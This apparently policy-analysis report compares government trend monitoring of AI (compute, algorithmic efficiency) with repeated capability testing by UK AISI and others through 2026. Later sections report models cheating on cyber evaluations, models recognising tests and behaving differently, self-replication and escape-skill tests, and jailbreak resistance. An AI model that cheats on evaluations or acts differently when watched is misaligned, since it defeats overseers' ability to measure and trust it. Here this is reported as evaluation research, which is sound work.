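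Algorithms are harder to measure because the main quantity, the compute needed for a given ability, has to be inferred from other data. A monitoring unit would also want to know how much developers use AI to improve AI, since that could change the rate of progress. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This shows rapid adoption inside the company, but not how much faster the research went.

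Stein and colleagues suggested tracking deployment by asking the companies that host models for their total volume of use, broken down by region and industry. Other agencies already collect comparable information. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI, and Britain's statistics office receives combined data from payment companies. Polls can help to measure harm. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026, after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Polls of individuals can miss attacks on companies, and three months is a short time, but such findings would still be useful to a minister deciding whether alarming test results had turned into widespread harm.

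### Why chip counts mislead

Analysts multiply the growth in training compute by the gain from better methods and call the result growth in effective compute.

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute used to train the largest models grows fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. After a year, a developer has four times as much compute and each unit does the work of three, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. If efficiency actually grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows twenty-four-fold.

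| | Compute alone | With threefold efficiency gains | With sixfold efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth after one year | 4 times | 12 times | 24 times |
| Growth after two years | 16 times | 144 times | 576 times |
| Time to grow 100-fold | 40 months | 22 months | 17 months |

The last row matters most to a government. Suppose officials believed that a dangerous ability would appear once effective compute had grown a hundredfold. They might have less than a year and a half to prepare, but if they looked only at chips, they would think they had more than three years.

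AISI chooses which models to test partly by their training compute, so the same error can affect that choice. Suppose a rule covers every model trained with at least 10^25 operations, and a particular ability takes 10^26 operations today. If the compute needed for that ability fell threefold each year, a developer could produce it after two years with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the rule would still just cover the model. If it fell sixfold each year, the developer would need only about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, and the model would fall outside the rule.

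The numbers in the example are close to published estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates a factor of about five, with a range of four to six. Outsiders have to estimate many of these figures, and errors in them affect how far the warning should be trusted. Training compute can outgrow chip sales for a time because a developer can devote more of its chips to one model or train for longer.

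The threefold efficiency figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which compared 231 models. It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many different AI tests on a single scale and separated the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Epoch AI summarised the result as needing about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability.

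In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, so it describes how little compute later developers need to catch up, including the effect of improvements made after pre-training. A government worried about small developers or open-weight models would care most about this rate, while the sixfold estimate is closer to what it needs to predict the next leading model. A unit that published a single "algorithmic progress" number would hide this difference.

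Chips also differ in ways that a standard count misses. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity by the usual measure had grown 2.6 times. An official who relied on the usual measure to plan for the number of AI agents in use would have expected little more than half the actual growth in capacity.

Developers know most of the missing figures. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked them to publish how quickly their models improve, measured in effective compute, and how much of that improvement comes from each cause, such as pre-training, later training, better algorithms and better data. They thought publishing the industry-wide technical measures would reveal little, because rival companies already understood most of them. They did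 not want a law requiring these disclosures, which leaves the decision with companies that have become more secretive since 2020.

### The recent American proposals

Washington think tanks have since used the argument for monitoring to ask for money. In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers argued in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* for "situational awareness", which they defined as the ability to detect and understand new AI capabilities and their implications for national security. All three work with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank.

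Their main argument concerns lead time. Many of the best responses to AI risks lie outside AI, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems, expanding protection against biological attack, or finding gaps in the government's legal powers. These take time, so waiting for firm evidence of harm would leave the country exposed. The three were also anxious not to damage a leading industry by acting too early on speculation. They thought better information would let the government regulate less and target its rules more accurately.

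CNAS's researchers wanted monitoring alongside testing, and treated pre-deployment evaluation as one of the main ways to achieve awareness. Cheaper, foreign and open-weight models usually match a new capability soon after a leading model has shown it. A test of today's best American model therefore shows what many more people will soon be able to use. According to Epoch AI's figures for October 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That may be enough time to repair the most exposed software, but it is very little for training a workforce.

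Egan and colleagues also described how badly experts had underestimated the pace of change. In 2022, a group of forecasters and specialists put the chance of an AI system officially winning a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3% and 8.6%, and a Google system won one. This supports Egan and colleagues' call for a government that watches AI closely. It also means that monitoring has to rest on measurements, since a unit that relied only on expert opinion would have told ministers that a gold medal was unlikely.

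Congress was asked for $59.2 million a year for the US centre, then called CAISI. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, asked for at least $84 million in 2026, after Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 showed a large jump in the ability to carry out cyber-attacks. CAISI had about $15 million at the time, including part of a loan.

The Institute for Progress wanted the money to prevent "more moments of surprise". According to the institute, the White House hurriedly set up a task force after the release of the two models, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an improvised meeting. Weeks later, the agency that helps defend critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

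It too called for monitoring alongside testing. Its largest item was $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Another $13.7 million would pay for continuous monitoring, much of it for running those evaluations on every important model, American or foreign, open or closed. The rest would go to studying how other countries use AI and helping intelligence agencies decide what to collect. A further $10.2 million would cover distributing findings, working with industry and representing the United States in international standards bodies.

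The America First Policy Institute similarly wanted a "frontier analysis unit" inside CAISI and kept the centre's evaluations for national security. None of these American proposals would have an institute give up model testing for trend monitoring. However, the results would serve a different purpose than in the testing programmes, since most of the defences the proposals discuss belong to governments and infrastructure operators rather than AI developers.

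### Whether anyone would act on the reports

One objection is that governments already receive plenty of reports and ignore many of them. The Institute for Progress wrote that the federal government was largely unprepared for Mythos and GPT-5.5 despite more than a year of warnings that AI was approaching their abilities. The electricity example is open to the same objection. The America First Policy Institute cited Epoch AI as the kind of small office that could have predicted the shortage, but Epoch AI was already publishing its research on compute trends. At least some of the knowledge existed, but no official had the job of deciding what to do about it.

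Inflation figures influence policy because a central bank has to set interest rates on a regular schedule and explain its choice. A minister who learns that effective compute is growing twelvefold a year has no equivalent decision to make that month. Test results are easier to act on, because developers can often fix faults before release.

Whittlestone and Clark anticipated this difficulty, describing a measurement body with poor connections to the rest of government as a "natural failure mode" of their own plan. They wanted each early project to answer a question that a particular department had already asked. Mulani and Whittlestone listed who would receive advice from their three-person team, including standards bodies, regulators and the National Security Council. The America First Policy Institute wanted a quarterly report to the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and congressional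 committees. Naming the recipients makes a report harder to lose, but they may still not act on it.

Stein and colleagues had more evidence for their answer, which was to tie each kind of data to a specific response. They noted that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report triggers a standard corrective action. The US Food and Drug Administration can act on what it learns about a drug already on sale by adding a warning or, in an extreme case, taking the drug off the market. Accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, so collecting the information was not enough by itself.

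An AI institute could apply the same principle by agreeing on the response before the measurement arrives. For example, it might agree with the cyber security agency that if open-weight models come within three months of the best closed models on cyber tasks, the agency will immediately offer infrastructure operators extra help with patching software. Egan and colleagues recommended contingency plans for AI risks, so that the government could act quickly, and regular reports to Congress. Fist and colleagues repeated the request for $84 million but thought the centre's position in government mattered more than its size. They wanted it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official.

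## The case for using repeated tests to measure trends

When an institute gives every leading model the same tasks, each test shows what the new model can do and adds a point to a series that tracks how fast models are improving. Supporters of repeated testing therefore think the choice between testing and monitoring is partly false, since the same specialists can do much of both.

The fullest example is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based mainly on the institute's own tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the UK government's announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was learning to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". Jade Leung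 said no government body had published stronger evidence on the speed of AI progress.

Outside researchers can repeat tests too, but AISI has some advantages. It sometimes gets models before release, or with different safeguards from the public version. It also has experts' scores to compare with the models' results, and it keeps its riskiest tasks secret. Starting late is also a disadvantage, because developers update old models. AISI tested later versions of some models released before 2025, which may make progress look slower than it was.

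### What AISI measured

AISI usually gave each model ten attempts at each task and averaged the results. Its charts show the best score that any model had reached by each date, so the line rises only when a new model sets a record. AISI did not name the models because it wanted to show the direction of the whole field.

| Area | Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Apprentice-level tasks solved | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
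| Software | Success on tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, compared with experts | 40% below in 2022 | 60% above in 2025 |
| Self-replication | Success on 11 tests of skills a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% in summer 2025 |
| Safeguards | Time a specialist needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

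Comparisons with experts need some care because AISI made its questions hard. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, and people with PhDs or similar experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that outscores the biology experts by 60% therefore gets only about 61% of the marks.

Other tests came closer to laboratory work. AISI asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and scored them out of ten, where a score below five meant the protocol lacked something essential. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. In a separate study, people without a scientific background tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one compared with those who had only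 the internet (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). Models were still weak at some longer tasks. They could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order.

The safeguards result is much weaker evidence of a trend, because the fortyfold increase in the effort needed to break safeguards comes from just two models. AISI found other recent models that fell to simple, widely available jailbreaks. Across the models in a public attack competition, general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The effort developers put into safeguards seems to matter more, so a model's release date is a poor guide to how well it is protected.

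### From test scores to a doubling time

Scores on a fixed set of tasks eventually stop being informative because no model can score above 100%, but the length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, developed a method for measuring this length, and AISI uses the method for its cyber tests.

AISI first estimates how long each task would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, used timings of real experts for just over a third of the tasks and specialists' estimates for the rest. AISI then runs a model on all of the tasks. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so analysts can fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, called its time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. This measures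 how long the tasks take a human expert, and the model may be much faster or slower.

AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It then plotted the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fitted an exponential curve, which gives the doubling time.

Suppose the best model in January can complete one-hour tasks at the chosen success rate, and the best model in September can complete four-hour tasks at the same rate. Task length has doubled twice in eight months, so the doubling time is four months. In general, analysts divide the months elapsed by the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which task length grew.

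The table and these projections start from a four-hour time horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, models will complete 32-hour tasks, or about four days of work, after another year. If the doubling time is really two months, they will complete 256-hour tasks, or more than six weeks of work.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 6 months | Horizon after 12 months | Time until models complete 40-hour tasks |
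|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 7 hours | 11 hours | 27 months |
| 4 months | 11 hours | 32 hours | 13 months |
| 2 months | 32 hours | 256 hours | 7 months |

A government with a two-year programme to train security specialists would finish it in time in the first row's scenario, but far too late in the others. The trend estimate also has to be accurate, because an error that would hardly matter over a month changes the forecast eightfold over a year.

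### How AISI's cyber estimate changed

In the Trends Report, AISI called its first estimate of the cyber doubling time, eight months, an upper bound, so it already suspected that progress was faster. The estimate that followed, 4.7 months, covered models released since late 2024, when developers began to offer reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon exceeded the trend implied by that estimate.

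To check how much the 4.7-month doubling time depended on any one model, AISI left out each model in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's figures for software tasks gave 4.2 months over the same period. Lyptus Research applied METR's method to cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

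The close agreement between AISI's and outsiders' estimates in cyber security makes the rough speed of progress much more believable. It also weakens the claim that an institute's series of measurements is unique, at least in that field. The claim is probably stronger in chemistry and biology, where AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks.

Ministers have already used the cyber series. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said officials would use AISI's findings to inform policy and their work with national security partners. On 15 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote to business leaders about the growing threat of cyber-attacks. In their letter, *AI cyber threats*, they warned that AI was taking over work that had needed rare expertise, and said AISI now assessed capabilities as doubling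 every four months, compared with every eight months before.

Trend monitors often struggle to get this kind of attention. A single test would have shown ministers that Mythos was a strong model, but repeated tests let them tell companies that the threat was growing faster than expected. Their message was less precise than AISI's results. AISI had measured the length of certain cyber tasks under fixed conditions, which is narrower than "capabilities". Its February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time also implies nearly sixfold growth in a year, while a four-month doubling time implies eightfold growth.

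### The gap between open and closed models

Repeated tests can also show how long a dangerous ability stays with a few companies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. For each open model, AISI looked for the earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

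GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on individual cyber tasks as the best closed models from February, a gap of four months. In a longer test called The Last Ones, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported the finding as a shrinking gap. Clark had co-written the 2021 proposal for government monitoring, and AISI was now supplying that kind of trend from its tests.

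The Last Ones, one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations (cyber ranges), has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours to complete. AISI treated the range results as weaker evidence than results from individual tasks because it had only a few ranges. The score also doesn't show whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

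Price matters as well as time. Using 100 million tokens in the range cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. That model was less capable in the range, but an attacker could run it dozens of times for the price of one closed-model attempt.

AISI warned that its results did not measure other abilities, and that open-weight developers might not match the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provided the first test of the second warning within weeks. In it, the British and American institutes examined a Chinese model just before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American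 models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so.

The gap therefore depends on what an institute counts. Three months is the time between first successes, but the best closed models completed the range in six or seven of ten attempts. A defender worried about criminals who can try repeatedly should care about the first success, while one worried about dependable automated attacks has more time.

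The American centre combines results from different tests on a single scale. Its approach is inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. A model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, so an even chance becomes a 91% chance. The centre can therefore draw a trend line for American models and compare Chinese models with it. Kimi K3's position was uncertain because the centre had to estimate it from a single set of 41 tasks.

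### Token limits change the trend

Measuring a trend requires test conditions that stay the same from year to year, even if they hold the newest models back, whereas a test of a single model should give it every chance to show what it can do. AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its cyber series to keep results comparable, and acknowledged that the limit understated what models could do.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the company Irregular found that evaluators needed much larger token budgets to understand recent models. Later that year, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how a higher token limit changed the trend. The best models had a time horizon of about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million.

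Among models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gave the doubling times as 67 to 91 days at the lower limit and 40 to 50 days at the higher one. Over a full year, these would imply growth of roughly 16 to 44 times at the lower limit and 160 to 560 times at the higher one, a range too wide for planning.

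The token limit flattens the trend because long tasks use more tokens, and newer models often run out on tasks they could have finished. Older models fail long tasks whatever the limit, so a low limit hardly affects their scores. AISI found that an hour-long task typically uses millions of tokens, and that no model had finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

Two details suggest caution about the horizons themselves. The longest task in AISI's set in May took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon exceeds anything it had tested by then. The two-hour figure also seems inconsistent with the near-perfect scores AISI reported that month on tasks of eight hours or more under the same limit. The horizons evidently depend a good deal on how analysts fit the curve.

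McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), researchers at AISI and two universities, gave up to 12 models far more tokens than usual on seven sets of tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On the cyber challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though gains varied widely between models. But nearly doubling an already large limit on a software test added only 0.3 points, and extra tokens made almost no difference on medical questions. A low limit is therefore a serious problem in cyber security tests but may be harmless in some other areas.

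McFadyen and colleagues recommended reporting a curve of success rate against token limit instead of a single score. An evaluator can give a model one long attempt at each task and record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at any limit *t* is the share of attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens. A single set of runs can give both the success rate at the old limit, for comparison with earlier models, and a higher rate at a larger limit, which comes closer to the new model's full ability.

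The extra token cost seems manageable. The cyber set had 71 tasks with five attempts each. If every attempt used all 50 million tokens, testing one model would cost about $15,000 at the price of the closed models in the open-weight comparison. That is small compared with AISI's £66 million a year, although newer models may cost more and the largest token budgets are ten or twenty times higher.

AISI has adopted much of this. It said it now evaluates leading models at several token limits and reports how their results change. It is also trying to find the smallest token budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. These methods do not yet remove the uncertainty, because on many cyber tasks nobody has found the point at which more tokens stop helping. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*,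 seven models released over 18 months got further in two cyber ranges as their token budgets grew, with no sign of levelling off.

An institute has to hold other test conditions steady besides the number of tokens. After AISI spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one leading model, the model's score on a set of practice cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a given level. If AISI improves its software every year, some of the apparent progress in models will come from the software, but if it keeps the old software, it will increasingly underestimate what a skilled attacker could do.

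### Running out of hard tasks

The limit of 2.5 million tokens also helps AISI measure time horizons, because it can make models fail some tasks. If a model's success rate never falls to 80%, the tasks cannot show where its time horizon is. By May 2026, AISI's cyber set had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and always solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. AISI said that it could not calculate the horizons at all without the limit.

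Longer tasks are expensive to add. To compare a model with people on a 20-hour task, an institute needs several experts willing to spend 20 hours on it, because any one of them may be unusually fast or slow. AISI had few human completion times for its six longest tasks. With so few tasks, adding one that AI models happen to do badly on could noticeably shorten the estimated time horizon.

UK AISI has responded by building harder tests. In May it said that it was developing new ranges and adding active defences to make them more realistic. The lack of such defences was a weakness of The Last Ones, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. When Mythos Preview first completed that range, UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks to which someone had already gained access. A later version of the model completed The Last Ones in six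 of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

Models are already solving the harder tests too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the most difficult range the institute had built. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with their cyber safeguards off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

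A minister can act on that result without an estimate of the doubling time. The National Cyber Security Centre issued its own warning to all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But a test that one model always fails and the next always passes gives little information about how fast ability is improving. It shows that ability passed a certain level between the two models, but not how far past it the newer models are.

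Each new set of tasks also risks starting a new series. An institute can connect the old and new sets by running several models on both, or by using a common scale like the American centre's. This takes planning, because the institute has to write the harder tasks while current models still fail some of the old ones. Security concerns can also interrupt a series, as when UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the 2026 accident.

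### Risks outside the series

A series covers only the abilities that someone wrote tasks for. AISI chose cyber security, chemistry and biology, and the skills a model would need to escape control because officials already considered them dangerous. If a new danger arises in another area, an institute may have no earlier scores to compare with the first alarming result. It can test old models that are still available, but it will have missed the early warning that the series was meant to provide.

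AISI cites METR's work suggesting that the length of tasks models can complete is growing in many fields, including mathematics and competitive programming. If so, an institute could learn something about untested abilities from tested ones. But AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so a rising average does not mean that every ability is improving.

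Repeated tests also don't show why models improved. If developers got longer horizons mainly by spending much more on computing, the trend may slow when money or electricity runs short. If they did so mainly through better methods, smaller developers may soon catch up. To tell these cases apart, an institute needs data on compute and algorithms, which tests of a model's abilities can't provide.

AISI said its Trends Report was not a forecast, and that success in controlled tests might not carry over to real conditions, where cost, delays and the difficulty of connecting a model to other systems all matter. It used surveys and data on AI use to study subjects its tests could not cover.

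How often an institute publishes matters too. The UK government said in December 2025 that the Trends Report was becoming a regular publication. By late November 2026, AISI's blog listed several updates on cyber security but no second edition of the report and no comparable update on chemistry and biology. Officials may have seen newer figures, but the latest public figures in those fields were almost a year old.

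## Which gives earlier and more reliable warning

Officials can use a warning only if it reaches them before they have to decide and they have good reason to believe it. The usual view is that tests of a single model tend to give believable but late warnings, while trend data give earlier but vaguer ones. Most of this view still holds after the events of 2026, but those events also exposed errors in both kinds of evidence.

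### What one test can show

In late 2024, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the limits of testing in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They explained that if a model breaks into a test system, this proves it can do at least that much. But if a model answers 60% of a set of cyber security questions, evaluators can infer only that it will do about as well on similar questions. Real attackers aren't limited to such questions, and they may get better results from the model than the evaluators did.

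A model's failure on a test proves much less than a success, because the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. In CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was already on the market, exploited only 5% of one common type of flaw. When researchers on another project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt and all of them in several.

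This claim still holds in 2026, although evaluators now understand one source of the error, token limits, much better. UK AISI compared human completion times with model token use across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and found that the time a person needs is a useful guide to the tokens a model will need. Evaluators can therefore estimate when a token limit is cutting a model off, but they have no such guide to techniques that nobody has tried. Tests also have an upper limit on the capability they can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours and was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

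Barnett and Thiergart were more hopeful about testing for criminal misuse. If evaluators are better than any attacker at getting dangerous help out of a model, their failure to get it is real evidence of safety. Developers can give them that advantage through the special access that AISI asks for. The advantage disappears once someone steals or publishes the model's weights. It also matters less once attackers can download another model with the same abilities, which has recently happened within months in cyber security.

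Predicting what later models can do from tests of current ones is harder still. Developers look for precursors, simpler skills that should appear before a dangerous one, and plan to stop or add protection when they find them. For example, a model will probably write ordinary programs before it can hide a back door in a complicated one. The plan works only if the gap between the two skills is longer than the interval between tests, so it fails if one improvement produces both skills together.

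*Declare and Justify*, a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), lists seven assumptions behind such predictions. One is that evaluators track everything that makes models better, including compute, data quality and changes to algorithms. Barnett and Thiergart thought this might be feasible if developers had to report these things honestly. So an institute that wants to forecast from its tests needs trend data as well.

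Barnett and Thiergart also wrote that nobody had a track record of forecasting from evaluations. AISI now has one, with about three years of comparable cyber results. The skills did appear roughly in order of difficulty, and models solved beginners' tasks before they could complete a simulated attack. But AISI has predicted speed poorly, since models have twice improved faster than it had estimated. The gap between levels can also be very short, as it was on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest attack simulation.

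Their objection about timing has grown stronger because AI systems now do much more of the companies' own research than they did when it was written. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could do damage inside the company during training or internal use. A test shortly before public release would come too late to prevent that.

### Cheating and models that recognise a test

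In July 2026 AISI showed that evaluators also have to check successes, which Barnett and Thiergart had treated as firm evidence. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some cyber tests.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model made 475 attempts, so evaluators had about 37 to 67 suspect attempts per model to deal with. AISI used an automated monitor to find them and warned that the monitor may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks developers' training methods explain much of the difference between models.

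If evaluators miss a successful shortcut, they will credit the model with an ability it hasn't shown, and the result is no longer a lower bound on its ability. AISI's staff read the records of its tests by hand, and to the best of their knowledge cheating has not inflated any result they have published. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators cannot replace reading the records with asking the models, because the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

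Careful checking is slow, and an institute with two weeks before a release may have to choose between a quick answer and a sound one. The same errors affect trend lines, because evaluators use these tests to track trends as well as to inform decisions, as Hamin and Edelman noted in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* on the American centre's blog.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) used a simple calculation to show how this would affect the value of testing.

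Suppose there is an even chance that a coding assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned assistant would plant a security flaw in 1% of its work. If evaluators run 1,000 tests and find no flaws, they can be almost certain that the assistant is safe, because the chance that a misaligned one would pass every test is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real work and behaves well in tests, it will pass all 1,000 just as a safe one would, and the chance that this assistant is misaligned will still be even.

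Current models fall somewhere between these extremes. When Kovařík and colleagues wrote in 2025, at least one model had correctly recognized that it was being tested, but they knew of no case in which a model's deception in a test had led to significant harm. The problem is most serious for tests of how a model behaves. Tests of a model's abilities already tend to give results that are too low, and a model that held back would lower them further.

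### Errors in compute estimates and forecasts

Trend monitoring also has errors, some of which came to light only recently. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal data on the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms and called training compute an inadequate guide to what a model can do.

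Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally assumed larger figures and that some of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before, stating that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOPs model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

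The new statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones may well have used more, as a commenter argued in a LessWrong discussion that began with backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. Anthropic included the later stages of training in its figures, so omitting them cannot be why the figures are low.

Wrong compute figures also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. The sixfold annual gain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rests partly on data about how much compute developers used. If test scores suggest that effective compute grew 24-fold in a year, and analysts believe a developer used four times as many operations as before, they will attribute the remaining factor of six to better methods. If the developer had only doubled its compute, better methods would account for a factor of 12. Overestimating compute by the same proportion every year would not affect the result,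 because only growth enters the calculation. Overestimates that grow over time would make methods look less important than they are, and governments would expect smaller developers to catch up later than they will.

Institutes could also monitor pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers use it to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems through practice.

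Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Loss did not reflect these differences in ability, and it may now overstate progress. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster in 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but tests of ability have shown no comparable acceleration. Researchers disagree about why.

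Forecasts built on such data can change quickly. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, reported that agentic coding had advanced faster than it expected. The group forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence.

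Less than three months later, the group revised its forecasts sharply. METR had examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The group now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

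METR's estimate was uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times the historical pace, and at the low end AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Others cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The forecasters had several theories about why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

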